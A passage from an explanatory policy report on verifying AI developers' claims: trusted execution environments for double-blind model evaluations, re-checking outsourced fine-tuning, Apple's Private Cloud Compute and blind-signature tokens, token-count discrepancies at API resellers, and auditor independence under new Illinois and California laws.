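The pilot showed that two organisations could agree on code and run it, but not that they would trust the system with anything valuable. Both could see GPT-2's architecture, whereas a developer would want to hide a frontier model's. The pilot used one AI chip, and Trask and colleagues warn that the timing of communication between many chips could leak information. They reported no attempt to attack the system. Nobody measured training compute or checked that the tested model was the one a developer offered its customers.

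Harack argues in *AI Verification* (2026) that the approach "could be applied at scale today". The pilot put five questions to a small public model, which is weak evidence for that claim. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* (August 2026) that the pilot missed the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

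### Google's model in Google's cloud

OpenMined reached that milestone in 2026 with Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside auditing of AI developers, tested the model with unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content.

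Google didn't want to reveal all its code for running the model. Trask and colleagues describe a way for a company to hide parts of its code and still show that those parts can't leak the evaluator's prompts. The hidden code may use only functions from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, and none of those functions can send data out of the TEE. But Gemini's code relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them was too much work for the project. AVERI agreed to go ahead although nobody outside Google could inspect all the code.

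Intel made the processor and Nvidia made the AI chip, but Google held most of the other roles. It owned the model and the cloud, its services signed and verified the attestation report, and it published the operating system that ran inside the TEE. The operating system's source code is open, but outsiders can't reproduce the exact builds because they include private signing keys. If Google's verification service had given a false pass, AVERI could have sent its secret prompts to a machine that copied them.

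Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), states that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. Under these arrangements, that claim depends partly on Google's honesty. The technical report is more careful and acknowledges that using Google's services requires more trust in Google. AVERI could have reduced the need for that trust by sending the evidence to a service outside Google. It could also have rented the TEE from another cloud company, if Google had been willing to send its weights there.

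A TEE usually adds little computing overhead. Both accounts by Trask and colleagues cite an overhead of less than 5% for Nvidia's H100, although neither project measured it. Inspecting a model's internal workings adds more. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells TEE-based services, reports a test by the policy organisation Pour Demain of a model with about 744 billion parameters on eight Nvidia H200 chips. With the inspection tools attached, the overhead was 33% to 38%. Tinfoil puts the usual overhead of Nvidia's TEE at 5% to 7% and attributes the rest to the tools.

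### Fine-tuning re-checked on the provider's side

The two evaluations ran whole models inside a TEE, but training needs far more memory. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system that trains a model on ordinary chips and later repeats small parts of the work inside a TEE. It is designed for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a proprietary model (train it further on the customer's data) but never see the weights. A provider could charge for three passes through 100,000 examples, make one pass through 50,000, and deliver a model good enough that the customer wouldn't notice.

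AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few of the model's layers for a few training steps. The provider stores the values that enter and leave each block and sends their hashes to the customer. After training, the customer picks some blocks at random. A TEE in the provider's data centre checks each block's stored values against the hashes, repeats the calculation and compares the results, allowing for small rounding differences. Only the verdict leaves the TEE, so the weights stay secret.

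Because the output of one block is the input of the next, the provider can't falsify a block without creating an inconsistency somewhere. The chain starts from the customer's data and the original model, whose hash the provider has to publish before it signs any contract. Nobody checks how the provider made that original model.

Larger blocks slow training less but take longer to check. Jin and colleagues measured the costs for 2,048 training examples:

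| Model | Block size | Extra training time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) | 2 layers, 4 steps | 28% | 304 GB | 30 seconds |
| Qwen3 | 4 layers, 16 steps | 11% | 179 GB | 122 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 2 layers, 4 steps | 36% | 201 GB | 21 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 | 4 layers, 16 steps | 18% | 131 GB | 76 seconds |

At these rates, one pass through 100,000 examples would produce about 6 to 15 terabytes of records.

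As in the earlier sampling example, the chance of detection depends on how much of the record is false. With blocks of 4 layers and 8 steps, the Llama test has 128 blocks. If the provider skips half the training steps, checking 5% of the blocks detects this 99.3% of the time. But if the provider alters 10% of the model's parameters at a single step, only one block is false, and checking half the blocks detects the change 50% of the time. Checking all 128 would take one TEE about 1.7 hours, compared with 76 seconds for the training, although several TEEs could share the work.

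The allowance for rounding errors is another possible weakness. When Jin and colleagues checked a finished model's answers using 16-bit numbers, normal rounding errors were large enough to hide deliberate manipulation, so they recommend at least 32-bit numbers for this check. During training, however, useful manipulations were much larger than the rounding errors, even with 16-bit numbers.

AFTUNE protects the customer from the provider as long as the provider can't tamper with the trusted execution environment (TEE). Jin and colleagues leave attacks on TEEs out of scope, even though the TEE runs on the provider's side. This protection also implicitly depends on the TEE's maker and whoever checks its attestation not helping the provider cheat.

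AFTUNE treats the customer as honest, so a regulator that relied on the customer's verdict would have to assume that the customer and the provider had not agreed to report a pass. A developer that trains its own model in its own data centre would be both customer and provider, so the regulator would have to choose the blocks and check the attestations itself.

AFTUNE can show that a provider skipped training steps it was paid to run, but like other forms of re-execution, it can't reveal an undeclared training run on other chips.

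### What regulators could gain from TEEs

Gloria Z argues that AI governance should use trusted execution environments (TEEs) because companies already have commercial reasons to develop them. Private AI chat services use attestation to assure customers that nobody can read their messages. If this became common, regulators could add their own checks to equipment that companies had already paid for, whereas hardware such as flexHEG would have to be developed from scratch.

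TEEs could also make monitoring less intrusive. A regulator might require every request to an AI model to pass through a safety filter and a program that logs the computing used. An auditor could check the attestation and the software's code to confirm that the filter and the logging program were in place, without reading anyone's conversations. Citizens' groups could use the same method to check that a government wasn't misusing AI for surveillance.

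Harack similarly considers existing TEEs good enough to begin verification with commercial models. But the makers of these TEEs didn't design them to resist great powers, and Harack wouldn't rely on them to protect state secrets. Anthropic points out that not all AI chips fully support this kind of protection.

### What an attestation leaves out

An attestation covers only what the server measured, and usually only at start-up. If the measurements omit a setting that can turn off the compute log, a developer can disable the log and still pass attestation. Gloria Z thinks such omissions may be the most likely way for attestation to fail. An attacker might also alter the software after start-up through a flaw in the operating system. Designers can address both problems by measuring every setting and removing features that could change the software later.

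An attestation describes only one virtual machine, a simulated computer that may share its hardware with others. This is a more serious problem for compute accounting, because the owner could start a second virtual machine that keeps no log. Neither machine could detect the other, and the first would still produce a genuine attestation.

Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and its owner diverts 1% of their capacity to hidden work. At full speed, the hidden work would reach 10^24 FLOP, a limit in a treaty MIRI has proposed, in about 116 days. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would take more than three years, so a small diversion matters less under European law than under a strict treaty.

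An auditor needs evidence about the whole chip or data centre, such as power readings or network traffic. Gloria Z also suggests testing whether a chip holds the declared model in its memory. The auditor would request a calculation that uses the model's weights and set a deadline too short for the chip to load them from elsewhere. Gloria Z concludes that nobody yet has a settled way to put a tight limit on undeclared computing, even in a known data centre.

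### Owners with access to the machine

In 2025, researchers published attacks that may let an owner with physical access to a server forge its evidence of what it ran. Intel and AMD replied that their trusted execution environments (TEEs) are not designed to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical security at the data centre can reduce the risk.

Guards and locked cages are a reasonable safeguard for a customer who rents from a large cloud company, because they help against the customer's main fears, which are other tenants, hackers and the occasional corrupt technician. They don't help a regulator when the prover owns the building, because the guards work for the prover. An owner who can forge evidence doesn't need help from the chip maker or the verification service, so keeping those parties separate no longer protects the regulator.

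This affects the arrangements differently. In the 2024 pilot, the machine belonged to Microsoft, which owned neither the model nor the questions. In the Gemini test, Google had both physical access and a possible use for the prompts. An AFTUNE provider has the most direct reason to forge evidence, because the TEE checks the provider's own work.

Regulators can restore some protection by controlling physical access to the machine. They could put the TEE at a site run by someone other than the owner, post their own guards, or seal the server and inspect it for damage, as in the designs by Shavit and by Petrie and Aarne. Software updates are less useful because, although a verification service can reject old firmware with a known flaw, new firmware can't keep the owner away from the hardware.

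The chip maker could use its keys to forge an attestation even if the chips were in a well-guarded building. Gloria Z suggests involving keys from several parties, so that no single company could do this. Gloria Z also favours open chip designs, as Shavit does, and projects such as OpenTitan and Caliptra already publish designs for the security components of chips. Outsiders would still have to check what the factory made, as they would with Petrie's security blocks.

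## AI services that separate the account check from the request

If a server's owner defeats its TEE, the owner can read whatever users send to it. Some consumer AI services limit the damage by also hiding who sent each request. One part of the service checks that the user has an account, another carries the request, and neither alone can link the person to the content. This kind of split permission check is already in everyday use, although it is meant to protect users rather than to police developers.

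### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

iPhones and Macs handle simple AI tasks themselves and send harder ones, such as summarising an email, to Apple's servers. The device decides which to do without telling the user. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets the requirement that nobody except the user can see this data, "not even Apple staff", and that the servers keep none of it after replying. Apple wants technology to enforce these promises, so that users don't have to rely on the company's good behaviour.

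Apple offers the service free to owners of its devices, so it has to turn away everyone else without learning who is asking. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, examined the software on an iPhone and a Mac and describe the following sequence:

1. The device proves to Apple's identity service that its user may use the system. It receives a long-lived access token for that user and device.
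2. The device sends this token to another Apple service through a relay that an outside company runs. In return it gets a batch of one-time tokens, up to a limit.
3. The device encrypts its request, attaches a one-time token and sends both through the relay.
4. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token. A server then decrypts the request, checks the long-lived token inside it and answers.

Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* calls the aim of this routing "non-targetability", which means that an attacker can't single out one user's requests. Each party sees only part of the picture:

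| Party | What it knows about the user | What it knows about the request |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's identity service | The account and device | Nothing |
| Outside relay | The network address | Only its encrypted form |
| Apple's gateway | Nothing beyond a valid one-time token | Only its encrypted form |
| Apple's server | Nothing, unless the request itself identifies the user | The full content |

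Apple operates everything in this table except the relay. It holds both the user's name and the content of the request, and only the relay and the token design keep it from matching them. Dittmar and colleagues state the non-collusion assumption explicitly, writing that privacy holds as long as Apple and the relay's operator exchange no information about network addresses.

### Signing a token without seeing it

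Apple's identity service would recognise a token later if it had seen the token when signing it. A blind signature prevents this by letting the service sign the token without seeing it. The process is like signing an envelope lined with carbon paper. The user writes a random serial number on a slip and seals it inside. An official checks the user's identity and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the slip. When the user later hands in the slip, the official can recognise the signature but has never seen the number.

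Apple uses a version based on RSA, a common signature method. In a toy example, the signer's public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. Every result is the remainder after division by 33.

1. The device picks the serial number 5 and a secret factor, 2. It calculates 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends the 7.
2. The signer checks the user's account, raises 7 to the power of its private key, and gets 28. It returns the 28.
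3. The device divides 28 by its secret factor and gets 14, the signature for serial number 5.
4. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, because 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5.

The signer saw 7 and 28 when it checked the account, and it sees 5 and 14 when the device uses the token. It can't tell that they belong together. Serial number 4 with a secret factor of 10 would also have produced a 7, and so would any other serial number the method allows, with a suitable factor. More computing power wouldn't help the signer, because the 7 doesn't contain the answer. IronCore Labs, a security company, quotes the standard for RSA blind signatures as promising that "the server learns nothing". (Real keys are hundreds of digits long, since anyone can find the private key that goes with 33.)

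A dishonest signer could get round blind signing by giving each user a different key. Every signature would still be blind, but the key needed to check it would identify the user. Even with only a thousand keys, the signer could sort a million users into groups of about a thousand. *The Privacy Pass Architecture* (Davidson, Iyengar and Wood, 2024) therefore recommends that devices confirm they have all received the same key.

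### Which parties can share an operator

*The Privacy Pass Architecture* is RFC 9576, an IETF document on anonymous tokens of this kind. It gives the work to three parties. An attester checks the user, for example through an account or a certified device. An issuer signs the token, and an origin, which is the service the user wants, accepts it. (In the terms of RFC 9334, this attester is a Verifier, and the user's device is the Attester.)

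Davidson and colleagues assume that parties with the same operator collude and that parties with different operators don't. They call the means of enforcing this "out of scope". They then work through four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Consequence for the user |
|---|---|
| One operator runs all three | Checks that identify the user, such as an account login, are unsuitable. Anonymity depends on delays between getting and using a token, or on hiding the network address |
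| One operator runs attester and issuer | Anonymity needs the same delays or hidden addresses. The issuer must not learn which service a token is for, or the operator could record which services a known person uses |
| One operator runs issuer and service | Any kind of user check is suitable, but the issuer must serve several services, or the attester can guess which one the user wants |
| Three separate operators | Any kind of user check is suitable. Tokens tied to one service still need an issuer that serves several |

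The blind signature still works under common ownership. Even with help from the issuer and the attester, the service can't tell from a token alone when it was signed. The joint operator matches tokens to signings using other information, mainly times and network addresses.

Suppose an issuer signs 600 tokens an hour at a steady rate. If the operator knows that a device used its token within six seconds of receiving it, about one signing could match the request. If the device could have received the token at any time in the past day, 14,400 signings could match. Devices can therefore protect their users by collecting tokens in advance, as Apple's do.

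Apple's service is closest to the first row of the table, because Apple checks the user, signs the tokens and runs the servers. But its first step identifies the user and the device, which Davidson and colleagues advise against when one operator runs everything. Apple compensates for this with stored tokens and the relay. If Apple bought the relay's operator, it could compare the address at the account check with the address behind each request, and the stored tokens would do little to hide the match.

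The relay follows Oblivious HTTP, which the IETF published as RFC 9458 in January 2024. It fails completely if the operators share their records, as does the two-operator routing that Kühlewind and colleagues described. The blind signature relies less on the parties not colluding, because a signer that shares all its records still can't unblind a token.

Users can collude too, by collecting tokens on many devices and passing them to one person who wants to exceed the limit. Davidson and colleagues call this a hoarding attack. An operator that runs both the issuer and the service has an advantage here, because it can compare the pattern of tokens issued with the pattern of tokens used and may notice the attack.

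Adding attesters can weaken the check on entitlement. If an issuer accepts users from five attesters, the service can't tell which one approved a particular user, so one corrupt attester casts doubt on every token. With the 5% risk per party from the earlier quorum example, the chance that at least one of the five is dishonest is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Requiring several attesters to approve each user would reduce this risk, but fewer users would pass, which would make it easier to work out who sent a given request.

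### What keeps the operators apart

Apple has an outside company run the relay, so nobody at Apple can order it to hand over its records. A contract could also forbid the two companies to share records, as Kühlewind and colleagues recommended. But users cannot tell whether the companies obey it, because the companies could compare records weeks later without changing anything on the user's device.

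Public logs guard against a different danger, that Apple might secretly run server software that stores requests. Apple publishes the software images its servers use and lets researchers run the same software. The user's device checks an attestation before it sends anything, and users can look up in a log which software handled their requests. This makes it harder for Apple to break its promise not to store requests, but it doesn't show what the relay's operator records.

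Dittmar and colleagues point out that Apple has released only part of the source code and that outsiders can't rebuild the programs from it, so they had to reverse-engineer the software on the device to check whether it followed the published design. It mostly did, but Apple's servers checked tokens less strictly than the documentation said. The researchers also found that a party holding all of a device's token data could tell which requests belonged together. Apple limits that risk by giving the complete set only to the server that handles the request.

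The flaws did not let the researchers use the service without a valid token, but they show how far a system can differ from its description without users noticing. Apple thanked the researchers and clarified the documentation, but did not change the checks.

Apple (2026) also published a SOC 3 report, a standard public report on a company's internal controls, for May 2025 to April 2026. In it, Apple's management vouches for its controls over the system that provisions Private Cloud Compute. Such a report can reassure users about Apple's own procedures, but it is weak evidence about what Apple might agree with an outside company.

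Meta's Private Processing, which runs AI features for WhatsApp, and Google's Private AI Compute both combine anonymous credentials, an outside relay and servers with TEEs. Both therefore need the relay's operator to keep users' IP addresses from the company that runs the servers. Meta relies on other companies' chips for its TEEs, whereas Google uses AI chips of its own design, so Google would need help from fewer outside companies than Meta would to falsify an attestation.

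### Resellers that count their own sales

Private Cloud Compute doesn't bill its users. Many other AI services charge per text token (a piece of text, not an access token), and the company that counts the text tokens usually also sends the bill.

The problem is easiest to see at companies that resell access to other firms' models. These companies are also called relays, but unlike Apple's relay, they can read and change everything that passes through them. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Proxy Knows Too Much* that this is possible because the customer's encrypted connection ends at the reseller, which opens a new one to the model's provider. The reseller therefore holds the question and the answer as unencrypted text.

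*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao et al., November 2026) reports tests of 20 such resellers that offered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten advertised lower prices than the official services and ten charged the same or more. The sample wasn't random and included only companies with an English interface that accepted small payments by card or PayPal. All requests came from the United States.

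Wu and colleagues couldn't see how much text a reseller sent to the provider, so they used two indirect checks. They sent identical requests to the resellers and to the official services and compared the input-token counts each reported. Where a reseller let customers read their account balance automatically, the researchers also compared the money deducted with the reported tokens multiplied by the listed price.

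Five of the 20 resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same request. For one question to GPT-6 Astra, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while three resellers reported 4,416 to 4,418. Of these, 4,224 were "cached", meaning the system had stored the text from earlier requests and charged less for it.

Six resellers had readable balances, and at all six the deduction matched the reported usage to the cent. Only one of them, which the study calls R11, was also among the five with large surpluses, so its customers were paying for the extra tokens. At R11's prices, the input for that one question cost about 0.09 cents, 17 times as much as 36 tokens would (about 0.005 cents). It would still take thousands of such questions to add up to a few dollars.

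The surplus doesn't prove fraud. A reseller may add its own instructions to every request, and these would appear as a fixed block of cached text. One reseller runs the model inside software for programmers, which could explain its surplus of about 59,500 tokens. But false counting would produce the same reports, and Wu and colleagues could not distinguish the two. Three resellers also reported slightly fewer tokens than the official service for some requests, which would not help them overcharge customers.

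R11's bill was arithmetically correct, but this showed only that the company had multiplied its own count by its own price. Comparing it with a figure from the official service exposed the surplus. A regulator checking a developer that owns its data centres has no such outside figure, because nobody sells an official version of the same training run. The developer also gains by counting too little if it is close to a legal threshold, whereas a reseller gains by counting too much.

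An ordinary cloud bill is more trustworthy than either, because the customer objects if the figure is too high and the seller loses money if it is too low. This protection disappears when the customer and seller have the same owner, and it is weak when the customer can't measure what it bought.

### What a signed receipt can prove

Xie and colleagues propose AEGIS, a system that prevents a reseller from reading its customers' text. It runs the part of the reseller's software that handles requests in a TEE, and the customer's software checks the attestation before sending anything. The reseller still chooses which account to use with the provider and still sends the bill, but it sees only encrypted text and figures such as the token count.

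AEGIS also passes on the provider's answer unchanged, so a customer would receive any token count the provider included and could dispute a bill that didn't match it. The sealed program has 851 lines of code and adds about six milliseconds to each request. The design assumes that the provider is honest and that nobody attacks the TEE physically.

Guan (2026), in *AEX*, proposes signed receipts, which don't require a TEE. A receipt works like this:

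1. The customer asks for a receipt and includes a fresh random number, as in attestation.
2. The signer, for example the model's provider, hashes the request it received and the response it is sending. It signs both hashes together.
3. The customer hashes the original request and the response that arrived, and compares the results with the receipt.

If a reseller has secretly added text to the request, the provider's hash won't match the customer's. A reseller that makes an agreed change can sign its own receipt linking the hash before the change to the hash after it. The customer can also require receipts, in which case a service that can't supply one is supposed to return an error.

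In Guan's examples, the signed response includes the token count. One lists 128 input tokens and 42 output tokens. A reseller that changed the 128 to 4,128 would invalidate the provider's signature. But the signature doesn't prove that the provider counted the tokens correctly, a limit that Wu and colleagues note for signed usage counts in general.

| A valid receipt shows | It leaves open |
|---|---|
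| The signer linked this response to this request | Whether the response is true |
| Nobody changed the token count after signing | Whether the count was correct when signed |
| Which declared changes to the request the trusted parties signed | Whether the provider added hidden instructions of its own |
| Which company signed | Which model produced the response |

A receipt signed by the provider gives the customer some protection against the reseller. If the reseller signs it instead, the receipt is only the reseller's own claim in a form that is harder to deny later. Guan acknowledges that the system can't help if the signer is malicious. For example, a provider that colluded with the reseller could sign a false count, and both could profit from it.

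The receipt also does not cover the payment. A reseller could deliver the provider's signed count of 36 tokens and still deduct the price of 4,418 tokens from the customer's balance. The customer would then have proof of the discrepancy, which R11's customers lack, but would still need to check the balance and complain.

Guan tested the prototype on one computer with a simulated provider. All 100 timed runs succeeded, and checking a receipt typically took 0.5 to 1.5 milliseconds. The speed is encouraging, but the tests provide little evidence about whether competing companies would agree on a format or publish the keys that customers need.

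### Permission without a total

Anonymous tokens and signed receipts don't show a regulator how much compute a developer used. Counts of text tokens cover only what customers bought, so they leave out training runs and the developer's internal use of its own models. They also don't measure compute directly, since a cached token takes less computation than a new one.

Anonymity makes the task even harder. Compute accounting has to add up everything one developer did, possibly at several cloud companies, but Apple's one-time tokens are designed to prevent anyone from adding up one user's requests. The gateway shouldn't be able to tell whether a hundred valid tokens came from a hundred people or from one.

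A regulator could still use the method to limit how much computing a developer buys. It might sign 100 blind tokens for the developer, each worth 10^24 FLOP, and require cloud companies to collect one before they supply that much computing. The developer could then buy up to 10^26 FLOP without revealing to the regulator when or where. None of the works discussed here proposes this, but the weaknesses of Privacy Pass suggest where it would fail.

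The cloud companies would have to share a list of used serial numbers. Otherwise, the developer could spend each token once at every cloud. Developers with spare tokens could pass them to one that had run out, which is the hoarding attack again. A cloud company could also supply chips without asking for a token, and the regulator would see only that some tokens remained unspent. The regulator would know how much computing it had permitted, but would need a meter outside the cloud company's control to find out how much took place.

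## Independent auditors of AI developers and who pays them

Even if a developer can't tamper with a compute meter, somebody has to read the meter and report the reading. Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, and no key or sealed chip stops a company and its auditor from agreeing on a false report. The auditor's independence depends on law and on what the auditor stands to gain or lose.

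### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that California and New York already had laws on transparency, safety and incident reporting for large developers, but neither required an annual audit. The Illinois law covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

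Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with specialists in frontier AI safety.

The Act limits the annual audit to one section, which deals mainly with the developer's safety plan, transparency reports and statements about risk. The audit doesn't have to test the duty to report serious incidents, because that duty is in another section. Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as covering the Act's obligations in general.

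The payment rule prevents the crudest deals, but a developer can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again. The Act sets no minimum term, and the developer can change auditors without anyone's permission. If one parent company owned both the developer and the auditor, neither subsidiary would necessarily have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't expressly forbid this arrangement, although it defines "affiliate" and uses the term elsewhere. Ordinary auditing standards would probably rule it out.

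From 2027, large developers must also tell the state who owns them, which could help it find such links. A privately held developer must list everyone with a stake of at least 5%, plus former holders from the past five years. A publicly traded one must list only owners of 50% or more, so a cloud company with a 30% stake wouldn't appear. The Act doesn't require auditors to provide a similar list.

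Auditors can see everything they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The developer may require them to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies. These restrictions help keep an auditor from passing its secrets to a rival, but they could leave a second auditor with little material for checking the first one's work.

The developer receives the report first and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Both offices can request access to the report, but the developer may still remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, so a regulator may know less about the findings than the developer does.

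A developer that skips the audit can be fined up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the first fine is at most 0.2% of that revenue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report, though other laws, such as those against fraud, might apply.

### Compute records in the Illinois law

Illinois doesn't require anyone to audit compute records. The Act mentions computing power only in its definitions, to establish which models and companies it covers. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, but the developer doesn't have to publish it. An auditor might argue that compute records are "reasonably necessary" to confirm that the safety plan covers all of the developer's frontier models, but the auditor doesn't have to ask for them.

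Under its definition, Illinois also relies on developers to report their own compute, as did the EU, US and UK schemes that Ansari examined. Suppose a developer's largest model took 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train, but the developer counts only 0.9 × 10^26. By its own count it isn't a frontier developer, so it never hires the auditor who might have found the error. To catch this, the state would need an independent figure before the audit duty begins, perhaps from a cloud company, but a developer that owns its cloud would control that figure too.

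### California's register of auditors

California enacted two laws in September 2026 that prepare for AI audits without requiring developers to have them. The first, AB 1405, creates a public register that anyone who audits an AI company's internal controls for compliance with California law must join from 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The table compares AB 1405 with the Illinois Act.

| | Illinois | California, AB 1405 |
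|---|---|---|
| Duty to have an audit | Large frontier developers, every year from 2028 | None |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The auditor may have no interest or relationship likely to impair its independence |
| Payment | The developer may pay, but not according to the result | Reasonable pay is allowed |
| Moving between jobs | No rule | Nobody may audit work they were responsible for at the developer in the past 12 months, or seek a job there during the audit |
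| Access | Everything reasonably necessary | No right of access, but the report must list gaps in the evidence |
| Who receives the report | The developer, then the state and the public with redactions | The developer |
| Penalty for a dishonest auditor | None in the Act | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
| Audit of compute records | Not required | Not required |

An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law forbids this only while the audit is under way, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job with the company days later. This is a serious gap because AI developers employ many of the people qualified to audit them.

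The law forbids auditors from evaluating systems they designed or ran, though licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules on independence instead. It also protects an auditor's employees if they report misconduct, whereas the whistleblower rules in the Illinois Act protect only certain employees of the developer.

The second law, SB 813, has the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state has until January 2028 to act on selecting and regulating them, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each organisation will have to report annually to the responsible agency and the legislature. State approval can keep unqualified organisations out, but a developer could still choose the most lenient of the approved ones.

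An early draft of the law would have made leniency more valuable to developers. If a certified model caused harm, courts would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The summary of the final law doesn't mention this presumption or compute records. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the California laws were a first step and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

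### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on AI safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Each company is to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the arrangement.

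The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor or refused to open its compute records would break a public promise but no law. Following the accord would probably not count towards compliance in Illinois, because the Illinois Act lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires audits at least roughly as strict.

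### Levels of assurance

Audits can range from a week of reading a company's documents to a year of monitoring its computers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, the auditor examines particular AI systems over a limited period. The highest level is continuous verification that should work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor.

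For compute, an auditor at the highest level would need evidence that the developer can't alter, such as readings from a sealed meter or a network tap, because it couldn't rely on the developer's own log. It would also need a way to find chips that the developer hasn't declared. An Illinois audit is much closer to the bottom of the scale because it relies largely on materials the developer supplies.

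A higher level makes the auditor harder to fool but no more honest. An auditor who watches the computers all year is also better able to help the developer hide something.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors' honesty comes from industrial pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there had to submit annual pollution audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a different system:

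- Each plant received an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if they had chosen the numbers in advance.

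Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (the standard deviation measures how widely pollution varies between plants). Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

Some auditors worked under both systems at once. They reported more truthfully about the plants in the new system, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But the plants received all the changes together, so the trial can't cleanly separate the effect of the central pool from that of the repeat checks.

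### What would work with five developers

Frontier AI has only a handful of developers and few people qualified to audit them, whereas Gujarat had hundreds of plants and plenty of auditors. Paying auditors from a central pool would be the easiest part of the Gujarat scheme to copy. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of running its law, so it could add audit fees to the same bill and hire the auditors itself. This would stop a developer from dismissing an auditor for a bad report. With five developers, though, each would still supply about a fifth of the pool, and they could lobby together to shrink it.

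Random assignment loses much of its value when there are few auditors. Suppose one qualified auditor is willing to lie for a particular developer. A developer that chooses its own auditor can pick that one every year. With a fresh random draw each year, its chances are:

| Qualified auditors | Chance of getting the dishonest one in a given year | Chance of getting it at least once in three years |
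|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 14% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% |
| 3 | 33% | 70% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% |

Rules against conflicts of interest shrink the pool of auditors further. If there are three auditors and one recently worked for the developer, the random draw is between the other two. Strict independence rules and random assignment can therefore work against each other until more auditors enter the market. Regulators may also hesitate to strike off a dishonest auditor if that removes a third of the country's auditing capacity.

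Repeat checks are better suited to compute records than to most of what Illinois wants audited. Two teams can count the same chip-hours or re-run the same segment of training, and a large difference between their results needs an explanation. But two teams could honestly disagree about whether a safety plan is adequate, so a conflicting second opinion wouldn't show that the first auditor lied. Bonuses for accuracy have the same problem, because they need a true figure to compare with the report. Each repeat check also exposes the developer's secrets to another team.

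A regulator also could not rely on the pattern that exposed the false readings in Gujarat. Hundreds of readings just below a limit are suspicious, but a single training run at 0.98 × 10^26 FLOP may only mean that the developer planned it to avoid the rules, which is legal.

### Auditors who lie for the company

Several auditors can examine the same company and combine their results, so that no single auditor decides the verdict. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) tests what happens when some of the auditors secretly work for the company. The paper studies discrimination by language models, for example in hiring or lending, but the problem of combining reports from auditors who may be lying also arises in compute checks.

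In the Auditopus system, each auditor has its own confidential set of test cases, which might be a hospital's patient records or an employer's job applications. The auditors send these cases to the model and share only the number of cases from each of two groups and the number in each group that got a positive decision. Adding up these counts across auditors gives the gap between the two groups' rates of positive decisions.

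Suppose the honest auditors submit 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, and the model approves 600 from group A and 400 from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. A dishonest auditor then claims to have tested 500 more applications from group B and seen all of them approved. The total for group B becomes 900 approvals out of 1,500, or 60%, and the gap disappears. The other auditors can't check the claim because they never see the test cases.

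Biswas and colleagues found the same weakness in a test on real online comments about Christians and Muslims. The test had 20 honest auditors, and the true gap was about 23 points. When every auditor reported once, two dishonest auditors were enough to make the model look fair, and a third pushed the estimated gap past zero.

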